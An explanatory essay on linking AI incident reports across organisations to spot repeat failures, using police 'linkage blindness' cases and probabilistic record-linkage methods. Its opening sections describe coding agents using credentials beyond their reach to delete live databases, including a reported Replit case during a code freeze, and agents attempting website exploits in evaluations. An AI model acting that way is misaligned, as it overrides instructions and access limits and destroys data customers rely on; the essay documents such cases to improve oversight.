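# Linking AI incident reports across organisations to detect repeat failures

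## What AI incident reports are and what it means to link them

An AI incident report describes an event in which an artificial intelligence system contributed to harm. Reports come from companies that build AI systems, companies that sell products based on them, outside testers, regulators and journalists, who mostly write them for their own purposes and keep them in their own files. Linking reports means identifying which describe the same event and which describe different events in which systems failed in the same way. If nobody links the reports, one organisation can repeat a failure that another has already experienced and understood.

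In a hypothetical case, a bicycle retailer pays a small software firm to maintain its web shop, and the firm does part of the work with a coding agent, a language model that can run commands. While cleaning up a test database, the agent meets an error. It finds a stored password that also opens the live database, and clears the error by deleting the order table there and creating an empty one. The firm restores most of the orders from a backup and files a ticket headed "permissions misconfigured". Nineteen days later, a chain of dental clinics loses its appointment book in the same way. The clinics buy their software from a different firm, whose product runs on the same model, and that firm records the incident as "agent ignored instruction". Both firms complain to the company that built the model. The first asks for its money back, so its complaint goes to billing, while the second firm's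 complaint goes to a queue for feedback on model behaviour. Both firms get replies, but nobody at any of the three companies learns that the same failure has happened twice.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures and vulnerabilities of AI agents, includes a real deletion of this kind. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on code changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

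### Reports, incidents and who sees what

A report is one party's account of an event. An incident is the event itself, in which an AI system contributed to harm or crossed a limit people had set for it. The deletion at the retailer is one incident, and the software firm's ticket and the complaint in the billing queue are two reports of it. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) likewise tells editors of that public collection not to count a lawsuit or a regulator's letter about an earlier event as a new incident. If a local newspaper describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and a regulator later investigates the obstruction, the editors should still have one incident, with the investigation added as further evidence.

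A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. If an engineer had cut the agent's connection a second before the deletion, the retailer's software firm would have had a near miss. Atherton and McGregor count an event as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down does not usually qualify, but one that a worker has to unplug does. Collections classify near misses differently. The AI Incident Database admits them as incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies, puts events that could plausibly lead to harm in a separate class, "hazards", in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition that covers both harm and near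 misses, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Legal definitions are narrower. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, expects some near misses to fall below the threshold for formal reporting, and recommends voluntary channels for them in its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

Three kinds of organisation recur in these accounts. The developer builds the model. The deployer uses it in a product or service, as the two software firms did. The evaluator tests it, sometimes on the developer's behalf and sometimes independently. Sources define these roles differently, which matters when matching records by role. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of AI incidents with company filings, notes that the AI Incident Database lists both Meta and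 the hackers as deployers in one incident at Meta, because the hackers used Meta's AI system. Under the European legal definition that the paper follows, a deployer is an organisation responsible for the system, and private users do not count.

In the invented case the evidence would lie roughly like this:

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The harm: missing orders or appointments, and the cost of recovering them | Why the agent did it |
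| Deployer | The instructions to the agent, the log of commands it ran, the passwords within its reach | Other deployers' tickets; changes inside the model |
| Developer | The model version, both complaints, perhaps some of the prompts and outputs | The customer's database and most of the damage |
| Evaluator | Transcripts of tests, possibly including one where the model met a similar error | What happened in real use, unless somebody passes it on |

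Only the developer heard about both deletions, which reached it as a refund request and a remark about obedience. No one in the table could have written a full account alone. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem, since signs of an incident may lie with partner companies, cloud providers and the makers of downstream applications, and no single actor sees all of them. Automated monitoring does not fill the gap. The paper cites an analysis by Yan and colleagues of incidents in generative AI cloud services, 38.3% of which were reported by people rather than monitors. For those incidents, much depends on how a person words the complaint and who receives it.

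Many companies do not call these records incident reports. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) uses the term "incident analogues" for the user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws that companies collect without describing them as harm. The two tickets and the two complaints are all incident analogues, so a search of the developer's files for "incidents" would have missed them.

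When an outside evaluator is involved, information about an incident can be divided differently between organisations. In late October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a company that builds safety tests for AI models, was running evaluations in which AI agents attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI could see what the agents did to its site. Trajectory knew which models it was running, but identified them to Epoch AI only as publicly available frontier models. Epoch AI did not name any model or developer in its published account (Incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database), because it had not verified for itself which ones took part. This was careful reporting, but it means that someone looking for other misconduct by the same model cannot find this case by searching for the model's name.

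### Two kinds of link

Record linkage means deciding which records, in one collection or several, concern the same person, event or thing. Incident reports can be linked in two ways. A same-incident link joins reports that describe one event, mainly to prevent double counting. A same-failure link joins different incidents that share a failure type or a cause. A failure type is a way of going wrong that can recur and is defined by its mechanism. In this example, an agent clears an error by deleting live data that it should not have been able to reach. The clinics' loss is a repeat failure because it is a second incident of this type, and it would be one whether it happened at the same organisation or another.

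Suppose the retailer's owner also talks to a trade journalist, who writes an article. There are now three reports of the retailer's deletion and two of the clinics', so five reports describe two incidents of one failure type. An analyst who treats every report as a separate event will count five deletions, and may conclude that the retailer's software firm had three in a month when it had only one.

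The opposite mistake, merging reports of two separate incidents, is easier to overlook because it looks like removing a duplicate. For example, an analyst might find two reports of a coding agent deleting a live database while fixing an error. Both agents ran on the same model, and both deletions happened in the same spring, so the analyst assumes the reports describe one incident and merges them. The merged record no longer shows that the failure happened twice, which was the most useful fact in the file.

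Reports of the same event are easy to confuse with reports of the same failure, but the two links need different evidence. Dates, places and the customer's name can largely settle whether two reports describe one event. For a same-failure link, those details can all differ, but the mechanism must match, and reports often leave it out. Two reports that read alike may be different newspapers' accounts of one event, or accounts of two events with the same cause, and measuring how similar their wording is will not show which.

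An identifier, a value unique to one person, model version or incident, makes linking reports much easier. If the software firm had quoted its own ticket number in the complaint to the developer, anyone with both documents could have linked them immediately. But no ticket number would have connected the retailer to the clinics. The model version might have narrowed the search to complaints about one product, though thousands of unrelated complaints would list the same version.

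Linkage can go wrong by joining records that do not belong together (a false link) or by failing to join records that do (a missed link). The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an automated collection of news about AI harms, appeared to contain both errors in its entries for 1 December 2026. One entry combined a test on a simulated network in the United Kingdom with real attacks on Canadian government services, while another listed an AI-assisted breach of Canadian government networks separately.

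Kumar and colleagues did same-incident linking by hand. They searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and found 602 candidate records. To find duplicates, they looked for identical identifiers, shared sources or quotations, the same vendor and date, and similar titles. A curator reviewed every proposed link. After 115 merges, 487 records remained, so nearly one in five candidates was a duplicate. Each remaining record has a permanent number that the registry never reassigns, and the published data include every merge decision so that outsiders can check the total.

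Same-failure links have no such settled routine. The AI Incident Database's closest equivalent is the "variant", which Atherton and McGregor define as a distinct incident with the same AI system, substantially similar causes and substantially similar harms. Where the system is unknown in either incident, they advise editors to use the looser "related incident" label, which does not establish a common cause. The two deletions would fit the variant definition awkwardly, because the guide says an AI system can include tools, interfaces and workflows as well as a model, so two firms' products might be two systems even if both contain the same model. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved the question of whether a recurring failure, or one model causing harm across many separate deployments, should count as one incident or many.

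### The public collections

McGregor founded the AI Incident Database in response to repeat failures, starting work in late 2018. He recalls that aviation and nuclear power collected their failures and learned from them, while companies working with AI "were repeating the same mistakes" because nobody had built a shared record. The database opened to the public in November 2020 with the help of the Partnership on AI. The Partnership's launch text gives the aim of avoiding repeated bad outcomes and cites the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system as one model. That system is a public list that gives each known software vulnerability a number, so that everyone can refer to it in the same way. The AI Incident Database also assigns numbers, but to events rather than flaws, so a flaw that causes ten events may end up under ten numbers.

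Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it belongs to an existing incident or needs a new one. The reports are public documents: news articles, court filings, regulators' notices, company statements and occasionally social media posts. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports just over 750 incidents. By mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached 1828, though the number of incidents is slightly lower because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, or about four reports per incident.

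The OECD's monitor is much larger, with about 19,500 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. It draws only on news and works almost without human editors. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and check each new group against similar entries. The software adds further articles to an entry for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to end up as a separate event. The monitor's total includes hazards, so it is not a count of failures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that 5,312 of the entries were hazards when the total was 14,530. The hazards added on 1 December 2026 include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could cause a collapse in asset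 prices.

AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, began in June 2019 as one professional's private project on reputational risk. The OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* catalogue entry describes it as independent of government and industry. AIAAIC's editors work by hand from public sources and submissions, and they include controversies as well as incidents. The submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, invites cases of demonstrable harm and cases in which secrecy about a system fed a public backlash. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) gives the most recent count, 1,478 entries, and cautions that one incident may appear in more than one collection.

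Adding the three totals would therefore count many events twice. As of September 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues had combined the three sets of records. They removed OECD entries that involved no actual harm, treated later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original event, and merged duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC and 6,129 from the OECD alone. This large-scale same-incident linking gives a better count of events but doesn't show which were repeat failures.

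It also does not show how many events never reached any of the three. Nobody can work out a collection's coverage, the share of relevant events it includes, from the collection alone. As Kumar and colleagues note, duplicates cannot reveal how many events went undisclosed or unfound. Which events get in depends partly on where editors look. Atherton (2026) reviewed the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July, noted a concentration of cases from Kosovo, and attributed such clusters to the editorial process. Inclusion depends even more on what becomes public. Allmendinger and colleagues were able to compare 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved, and found that the companies had themselves reported fewer than 2% of them.

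In the invented case, the trade journalist's article might have brought the retailer's deletion into all three collections. No journalist covered the clinics' deletion, so it would be in none of them, and even a diligent search would find only one event. McGregor had anticipated this gap and hoped that companies and governments would keep their own incident collections and share the data, so that public reporting would be only one part of the record. He writes that eight years after he started, this has not happened as he hoped, and he attributes much of the companies' reluctance to fear of lawsuits.

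## Why records of one offender stay apart

Police forces had this problem decades before AI companies did. A man who attacks women in three cities leaves a file with three different police forces, and each file may look like an isolated crime. Egger (1984), in *Working Definition of Serial Murder and the Reduction of Linkage Blindness*, partly blamed the extent of serial murder in the United States on police agencies sharing almost nothing about their unsolved cases. Egger (1990), in *Serial Murder*, used "linkage blindness" for the failure of police to link several murders to one killer. The term also applies more generally to investigators' failure to see that cases in different agencies' files are connected. Nobody knew how often this happened. American police knew no motive for about 4,200 murders a year, a fifth of the total, and the serial murders were among these. Egger put some hope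 in ViCAP, a national FBI database then in preparation.

Other failures can look just like linkage blindness to an outsider. If a victim never goes to the police, there is no record to link. If she reports the crime but the officer writes nothing down, there is still no record, even though someone in the agency knew. Sometimes a person sees the connection and tells the organisation, which does nothing. The offender stays free in every case, but better matching helps only with linkage blindness.

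All of these failures occurred in two British cases, the hunt for the "Yorkshire Ripper" and the police handling of Ian Huntley before he murdered two girls in Soham.

### The Yorkshire Ripper incident room

Peter Sutcliffe, a lorry driver from Bradford, murdered 13 women and tried to murder seven more in northern England between 1975 and 1980. An inspector of police forces reviewed the case for the Home Secretary in *The Yorkshire Ripper Case* (Byford, 1981). He concluded that officers should have arrested Sutcliffe much earlier on facts they already had, most of which were in one police station in Leeds.

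The inquiry kept its records on paper. Detectives wrote up each interview, and clerks filed the papers and made index cards for the people and vehicles in them. To find out whether the police already knew a man, a clerk looked up his card and pulled the papers it referred to. Staff had no other way to search the files, so a fact without a card was almost impossible to find. By the end, the index covered 267,962 people, and the room had received 30,926 statements.

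The vehicle records were worse. In February 1977 the killer left tyre marks at a murder scene in Leeds, and the police listed 53,000 owners whose cars could have made them. Sutcliffe was on the list. But the clerks filed the owners' cards only by registration number, so when detectives first interviewed him nine months later, about a different clue, they could not look up his name and find that he owned one of those cars. The room eventually had 14 separate vehicle indexes.

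The Police National Computer helped less than it might have. From June 1978, officers noted the registration numbers of cars in red-light districts, and the computer listed any car seen in more than one such area. It could not search these sightings by owner's name. In March 1979 a woman survived a hammer attack and said she had seen her attacker sitting in a dark Sunbeam Rapier. A detective inspector obtained a printout of all 850 Rapiers and similar Alpines in the system. Sutcliffe's car was there with 46 sightings, and was one of only three on the list that officers had seen in the red-light districts of three cities. The officers who received the printout did not know how to read it, and nobody followed it up. Byford estimated that anyone who understood the area codes could have picked out the three cars in under half an hour.

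Detectives interviewed Sutcliffe nine times before his arrest. Byford established what each pair of officers knew about the earlier visits:

| Date | Reason for the interview | Earlier interviews the officers knew about |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 1977 | New £5 note in a victim's handbag, probably from a local firm's wages | There were none |
| 8 November 1977 | Follow-up | 1 of 1 |
| 13 August 1978 | Car seen in two cities' red-light districts | 2 of 2 |
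| 23 November 1978 | Follow-up | 3 of 3 |
| 29 July 1979 | Car seen in three cities' red-light districts | 0 of 4 |
| 23 October 1979 | Follow-up to November 1978 | 4 of 5 |
| 13 January 1980 | The £5 note again | 2 of 6 |
| 30 January 1980 | Follow-up | 6 of 7 |
| 7 February 1980 | Follow-up | 7 of 8 |

The most damaging gap in the records involved the interview of July 1979. Constables Laptew and Greenwood spent almost two hours with Sutcliffe and his wife without knowing about the four earlier visits. They considered arresting him and reported that there was "something not quite right" about him. None of the four pairs of officers who visited later knew about that interview.

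Detectives tracing the £5 note had first interviewed about 8,000 employees of firms that might have paid it out. By January 1980 the Greater Manchester Police, with help from two banks, had cut the field to 241 people. Staff in Leeds checked these names against their index and reported that they already had information on seven, when they actually had it on 18. Sutcliffe was among the 11 they missed, and he was the only one of the 18 who had come up in the two-city sightings, the three-city sightings and the tyre inquiry. Byford called the failed search inexcusable. A few weeks later, seven of the eight officers who had conducted the four interviews with Sutcliffe between July 1979 and the end of January 1980 were working at the same police station. Several of them had doubts about him, but they never pooled what they knew.

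By then a hoax was misdirecting the inquiry. Between March 1978 and June 1979, a man calling himself Jack the Ripper sent three letters and a tape recording of himself speaking with a north-eastern accent. He claimed to have committed the Yorkshire murders and an unsolved one in Preston. Saliva on the third envelope came from someone with the same blood group as the Preston killer, and senior officers in West Yorkshire took this as strong support for his claim. Only 6% of men belonged to that group, but about one hoaxer in 17 would still have matched by chance.

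An inspector in another force, Northumbria, went through old newspapers and found that a diligent reader could have learned everything in the letters from them, including the suggested connection with Preston. He also noticed that the letters did not mention Yvonne Pearson, who was already dead when the man wrote the first two but whose body had not been found. The real killer could have proved his identity by mentioning her.

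West Yorkshire's senior officers still issued a notice in September 1979 telling forces across the country that they could rule out any man whose accent or blood group was different from the hoaxer's. They softened the rule within a fortnight, but many detectives went on looking for a man from the north-east. Sutcliffe had a quiet Yorkshire accent. Laptew's report was filed away because Sutcliffe's handwriting did not match the letters, and a different superintendent ruled Sutcliffe out on similar grounds after the October interview. In record linkage terms, a false link between the letters and the murders caused missed links between Sutcliffe and the murders. Byford held that detectives should rule a person out only when the facts make guilt impossible, for example because he was in prison at the time. While the hoax misdirected the inquiry, Sutcliffe killed three women and severely injured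 two more.

Some of the failures were unrelated to linking. A sergeant who interviewed Sutcliffe in January 1980 wrote in his pocket book that Sutcliffe was "a strange runner" but did not tell his superiors, so his unease never entered the shared record. In November 1980 Sutcliffe's friend Trevor Birdsall wrote to the police anonymously, naming him as the probable killer. Staff marked the letter "Priority No 1" and left it in a tray. It was still there on 2 January 1981, when officers on a routine patrol in Sheffield arrested Sutcliffe in a car with stolen number plates.

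### Ian Huntley and the Soham murders

In August 2002 Ian Huntley, a school caretaker, murdered Holly Wells and Jessica Chapman in Soham, Cambridgeshire, England. He had already come to the attention of another police force, Humberside, over nine allegations. After his conviction in December 2003, the Home Secretary asked Sir Michael Bichard to examine how the Humberside and Cambridgeshire forces kept intelligence, vetted people and shared information with other agencies. The inquiry published its report in June 2004 but, unusually, continued afterwards, according to the National Archives.

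In July 1999 Constable Michael Harding, a Humberside officer investigating a rape allegation, saw the pattern and wrote an intelligence report that called Huntley a "serial sex attacker". He sent it to the local intelligence bureau, and the force deleted it a year later. According to The Independent's *Police deleted report linking Huntley to sex attacks*, counsel told the inquiry that no other officer had ever drafted an intelligence report on Huntley. Harding had made the link that Sutcliffe's interviewers never made, but it existed only in his report. After the deletion, the force had only whatever it had kept on the individual allegations.

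Huntley had also changed his name, taking his mother's surname, Nixon, in 1999 after his parents separated, as Community Care's *The flaws that Bichard must address* recounts. When he applied for the caretaker's job, Cambridgeshire police searched only for Nixon, so they would have missed even a complete record under Huntley. A recruitment manager told the inquiry that the Criminal Records Bureau, the national vetting service, could not check for aliases or verify the addresses that applicants supplied. It used those addresses to choose which police force to ask, so an applicant who left out an old address could keep it from asking the force that knew him.

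### The causes

Taken together, the two cases suggest six reasons why records of one offender stay apart.

Agencies tend to divide their files along the limits of their authority. Each chief constable had full control of operations in his own area, and nobody could make him give up any of it. When Sutcliffe killed Jean Jordan in Manchester in October 1977, detectives clearly linked her murder to the Yorkshire ones, yet the Greater Manchester force set up its own incident room and ran a separate inquiry. A few years earlier, four forces had run separate inquiries into the crimes of Donald Neilson, known as the Black Panther. None of them identified him, and a routine patrol caught him, as one later caught Sutcliffe. Byford recommended putting one officer in command of the whole series. He considered the objection that a single commander's mistakes would do more harm, but rejected it because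 having several independent commanders had not prevented West Yorkshire's mistakes.

Records kept in separate formats can't be searched together. Provincial forces used to call in Scotland Yard for difficult murders, and the visiting detectives brought a common filing system. After mergers in 1967 and 1974, the forces were large enough to manage alone, so they stopped calling and their systems became different. West Yorkshire itself combined three older forces, whose detectives kept to their former methods. Formats also differ in what they leave out. Sutcliffe had an old conviction for going equipped to steal. The national record card showed that he had been carrying a hammer, but the local card, which West Yorkshire relied on, did not.

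Deletion rules, which limit how long an agency keeps a record, make linking harder because a record may start to matter only when the next one arrives. In 1969, before the first known Ripper attack, Sutcliffe struck a woman with a stone in a sock, and police arrested him in a red-light area with a hammer. The police later destroyed both files in what Byford called "a perfectly legitimate" clear-out. An agency that is unsure what privacy law allows may also delete or withhold more than it has to. Humberside Police blamed the Data Protection Act for its failures over Huntley. Out-Law's *Data Protection Act not to blame, says Bichard report* reports that Bichard rejected that explanation and severely criticised the force and its chief constable.

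The privacy worry had some basis, though. The red-light observations produced 5.4 million sightings, many of people who were only driving through. Partly to protect these people, the police kept the operation secret even from the drivers they questioned, so a constable had to ask Sutcliffe about his evenings without revealing that officers had seen his car. Byford accepted that computer privacy mattered but thought effective police action should come first when a killer was at large.

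Changed names are a problem because most searches start from a name, and any other identifier that a person can replace causes the same problem. Sutcliffe owned five cars between his first known attack in 1975 and his arrest. The index did not include owners' names, so it could not be used to link one car's registration number to the next. He had already sold the Sunbeam Rapier when Laptew and Greenwood came to ask about it.

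An agency that shares information may also get no reward for its work if another agency solves the case. Northumbria's police authority spent more than £600,000 looking for the letter writer, although its senior officers believed they were chasing a hoaxer. West Yorkshire did not act on their analysis. The receiving agency can also have reasons to resist. In September 1978 a Manchester inspector worked out that the tyre marks fitted only two models, one of them the Ford Corsair, which Sutcliffe had owned. West Yorkshire had already spent heavily on searching for a different range of cars and kept looking for those until his arrest. Byford wrote that accepting the finding would have meant admitting that much of two years' effort had been wasted. He also noted that solving murders was a matter of local prestige.

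Finally, some cases are too minor on their own for any agency to put much effort into, even if the series is serious. In 1969 the police did not charge Sutcliffe over the stone, and they treated the hammer as a burglar's tool. His first two known hammer attacks, in the summer of 1975, were grave crimes, but the police and the press handled them as local incidents, and detectives did not add them to the series until June 1978. Detectives never made full use of what the survivors of such attacks could tell them. Byford found that the survivors' descriptions, compared side by side, clearly pointed to a dark-haired man with a beard and moustache. Three of the women could also have told detectives that he did not have a north-eastern accent, so the unlinked cases contained evidence against the hoax.

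Fraudsters create two of these obstacles, changed names and small cases, on purpose. Huntley's new surname had a family explanation, but a fraudster picks an alias so that the records will not match. Suppose a woman borrows £300 from each of eight lenders, giving a slightly different name and date of birth each time, and repays nothing. Each lender writes off losses below £500 without investigating, so she takes £2,400 and no lender opens a file. If the lenders pool only the cases they investigate, her loans will not be included. To catch her, they would have to share losses that each considers trivial, and compare them on something other than the name.

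### HOLMES and the Police National Database

Byford's main lesson for incident rooms was that all forces should adopt the same procedures. He thought this would matter even more with computers, because forces could not combine their records on a computer if each indexed its papers differently. In January 1982, a minister told the House of Lords that work on computer facilities for incident rooms was under way (Hansard, 1982). One peer asked why nobody had noticed the failings during the five years of the murders. The minister answered that the annual inspection of a force lasted only a few days and had to cover everything it did, whereas Byford had spent five months on one case with an expert team.

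The result was HOLMES, the Home Office Large Major Enquiry System, which British forces began using in the mid-1980s. It moved the incident room's statements and indexes onto a computer. Byford had included a diagram of an experimental system of this kind that indexed every word of every document. Such a system would not have stopped senior officers from believing the tape, but it would have let a detective find a car owner's name even if no clerk had made out a card for it. Detectives could also have checked 241 names without relying on tired staff to search through drawers.

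BBC News' *Sir Lawrence Byford* credits his report with procedural changes across the country's police forces, although the public could not read it until 2006. In The Stray Ferret's *Yorkshire Ripper case ‘fundamentally changed’ policing, says former top cop*, a retired detective superintendent calls the changes "fundamental". The detective's experience gives that judgement some weight, but it does not show how many serial offenders the police have caught sooner.

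HOLMES supports major inquiries that the police have already opened, so it would have been little help in vetting Huntley for the caretaker's job, when nobody had opened one into him. Bichard called for a national police intelligence system, and in 2011 forces got the Police National Database, which lets them search one another's records. With it, Cambridgeshire could have seen whatever Humberside still held under the name Huntley. But Harding's report would still have been gone, and a search for Nixon would have found Huntley's records only if somebody had recorded both names together. The database removes much of the jurisdictional barrier, but it depends on each force to keep its records and enter them properly.

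Later reviews continued to find unconnected records. In November 2012 the Home Secretary asked the police inspectorate to examine what forces had known about Jimmy Savile, a television presenter who had sexually abused people over several decades. West Yorkshire Police and Crime Panel's *Operation Newgreen* gives the period under review as 1964 to 2012. The inspectors found that police had failed to connect allegations in different forces' files. Most of those years came before the database, so the finding is better evidence of how long records can stay unconnected than of whether the database works.

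Tonkin, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, wrote in June 2024 that many British police analysts still had no automated system for finding linked crimes and searched thousands of records by hand. He added that the systems other analysts had were rarely based on good research. His university is helping to build such software, so he has an interest in saying it is needed. He also blamed cuts in the number of analysts and a general lack of training in what crime linkage is and when it helps.

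## Matching records about the same person

The simplest way to match a person's records across two agencies is to look for an identifier that both hold, such as a prison number. A computer can compare millions of numbers in seconds, and it will rarely link two different people's records unless somebody mistyped a digit. But both agencies have to use the same number, and the courts, prisons and probation service in England and Wales share no consistent identifier for a person, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Splink* (2021). They developed their record systems at different times and for different purposes.

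An agency without a shared number can instead require names and dates of birth to match exactly, but this misses records that contain ordinary mistakes. A clerk may type 1967 for 1976, or leave out a middle name that another clerk included. People also change their names when they marry, and some give false details. A search for Nixon will not find a record filed under Huntley, and a record with either field left blank will not match at all.

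Court records from Harris County, Texas, show how much names and birth dates can vary for the same person. The county gives each defendant a number tied to their fingerprints, but keeps the name and birth date on each case as staff first entered them. Gross and Mueller-Smith (2021), in *Modernizing Person-Level Entity Resolution with Biometrically Linked Records*, found about 1.3 million defendants in the files for 1980 to 2017, with 1.7 million different combinations of name and birth date. Defendants who appeared more than once averaged 1.47 combinations each. Treating each combination as a separate person would overcount defendants by about 400,000.

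### Match weights

A person comparing two records by eye can match them even if some details differ. She gives more weight to a shared birth date than to a shared town, and little weight to a different address. Fellegi and Sunter, who then both worked at Canada's national statistics bureau, expressed this kind of judgement mathematically in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969).

Their method uses two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees if the records truly concern the same person. Errors and changes keep it below 1. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence if the records concern different people. The match weight then depends on what the comparison shows:

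- if the field agrees, the weight is log2(m/u);
- if the field disagrees, the weight is log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)).

Each positive point of weight doubles the odds that the records match, and each negative point halves them. To get the final odds, an analyst adds the weights of all the fields to the logarithm of the prior odds, which are the odds before anyone looks at the fields.

Suppose a court and a probation office each hold a large file, and that if someone drew one record from each at random, the odds that both concerned the same man would be one in a million. The logarithm of those odds is −19.93. The two agencies compare three fields:

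| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.89 | −4.32 |
| Birth date | 0.95 | 0.00005 | +14.21 | −4.32 |
| Postcode | 0.7 | 0.0005 | +10.45 | −1.74 |

The u for birth date is roughly what it would be if the people in the files were born evenly over 55 years, or about 20,000 days. Postcode has the lowest m because people move, so a different postcode counts only slightly against a match.

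Now take two records that agree on surname and birth date but have different postcodes. The total is −19.93 + 9.89 + 14.21 − 1.74, or about 2.4. That makes the odds about 5.4 to 1 and the probability of a match 0.84. The same calculation for other results gives:

| Surname | Birth date | Postcode | Odds of a match | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | About 25,000 | 0.99996 |
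| Agrees | Agrees | Differs | 5.4 | 0.84 |
| False | Agrees | Agrees | 1.3 | 0.57 |
| False | Agrees | Differs | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The matching is very unlikely to find a man who gives a false surname and has also moved house. An m of 0.95 for surname suits a population whose surnames differ mainly through typing errors, and a lower value would suit habitual fraudsters better. But even an m of 0.5 raises the odds in the last row only to about 0.003. To find this man, the agencies need another field that he has not changed, such as a phone number or a bank account.

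Fellegi and Sunter also showed that a rare surname should carry more weight than a common one, because two strangers are less likely to share it. A field missing from either record gets a weight of zero. They suggested working out m and u from known error rates and name frequencies, or estimating them from the files themselves. Modern software often estimates them from the files with a procedure called expectation-maximisation, which doesn't require anyone to label pairs by hand. It starts with guesses for m and u, uses them to calculate how likely each pair is to match, then recalculates m and u, repeating these steps until the values barely change.

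Adding the weights is valid only if the fields are independent, meaning that a coincidence or error in one field does not make one in another more likely. Twin brothers who live with their parents share a surname, birth date and postcode, so the table would give odds of 25,000 to 1 that they are one man. Independence also fails when people lie. Someone who invents a surname may well invent a birth date too, and the method then counts both false details against a match as if they were unrelated errors.

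The method also works for events. *Probabilistic Record Linkage of Two Gun Violence Data Sets* (2025) linked 36,245 records of American shootings from the Gun Violence Archive with 30,592 from a government system that records violent deaths. It accepted pairs with a match probability of at least 0.85 and found 27,420 matches. The researchers checked matches by comparing written descriptions where both data sets had one, but classed some pairs as undetermined because the descriptions contained too little detail. Reports of AI failures often lack structured fields such as the date and place recorded for shootings, so attempts to match them have relied more on comparing their wording.

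### Thresholds, blocking and chains

Even a very low error rate can produce many false links, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of records. Doubling the number of records roughly quadruples the number of pairs. A file of 10,000 records contains about 50 million pairs, so software that makes one false link per 100,000 pairs would make about 500. If the file contains 1,000 true matches and the software finds 900 of them, more than a third of its links would be wrong, even though it correctly judged 99.999% of the pairs that belong to different people.

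One way to limit the damage is to let the software decide only the clear cases. Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds: the software links any pair above the upper one and rejects any pair below the lower one, and a person reviews the rest. Review is expensive, and Fellegi and Sunter proved that once an agency has fixed how many false and missed links it will tolerate, ranking the pairs by the ratio of m to u leaves the fewest to review. With thresholds at probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, a clerk would review the man who had moved, at 0.84, and the man with a false surname and his old postcode, at 0.57, but the software would reject the match for the man who had changed both without anyone checking it.

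The right thresholds depend on what the links are for. A criminologist studying reoffending can accept some false links if they are rare enough not to distort the averages. An employer deciding whether to hire someone needs a much stricter upper threshold, because a single false link can lead them to reject an innocent person.

Large files also contain too many pairs for a computer to compare them all. Analysts therefore use blocking, comparing only records that already agree on something, such as year of birth. Gross and Mueller-Smith combined the Harris County data with records from Texas state prisons, which produced about 2 trillion possible pairs. They used ten overlapping blocks. One contained records with the same birth date and similar-sounding first names, so two records for a man who had changed only his surname would still be compared. Other blocks required both names to sound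 alike but only one part of the birth date to agree. Together the blocks cut the task to 17.6 million pairs and kept 95.2% of the true matches.

The software could not find the other 4.8% of true matches (32,211 pairs), however good its weights were. The names and birth dates in these pairs were so different that the researchers doubted any method of this type would have joined them. They suspected that mistakes in the fingerprint entries explained some of these pairs and deliberate aliases explained others. Blocking is therefore most likely to miss the people who try hardest to hide their identity.

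After comparing pairs of records, the software groups the records by person. Usually, if record A matches B and B matches C, it assigns all three to the same person. This helps when someone's details change gradually, because their first and last records may have little in common. But it can also merge different people. For example, suppose a father and son are both called Thomas Reed and live at the same address. Their full records have different birth dates, so the software keeps them apart. If a court then adds a record for "T. Reed" at that address with no birth date, that record matches both men, and the software treats them as one person.

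Chains also multiply errors, because one false link between a group of 30 records and a group of 40 creates 1,200 false pairs. Analysts can reduce this risk by reviewing unusually large groups, or by refusing to merge groups that contain contradictory birth dates. But the birth-date rule will also separate the records of a person who has lied about their age.

### Fingerprints and DNA

A person's fingerprints stay the same whatever name they give. Prints from the same person almost always agree (m is close to 1), and prints from different people very rarely do (u is very small), so a fingerprint match can outweigh the mismatches caused by a false name, birth date and address combined. Gross and Mueller-Smith cite tests in which the best automated systems had false-positive and false-negative rates of about 0.1%. Some of these errors occur because the software uses less information than a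 full print contains.

DNA can be even stronger. Forensic scientists commonly put the chance that an unrelated person shares a full profile at less than one in a billion, which gives a match weight of about 30. The blood group that misled the Yorkshire Ripper detectives, shared by 6% of men, had a weight of about 4. In 2005, West Yorkshire Police matched DNA from one of the hoaxer's envelopes to John Humble, a Sunderland man whose profile was already in the national database. But identical twins share a DNA profile, though their fingerprints differ, and a damaged or mixed sample may yield only a partial profile.

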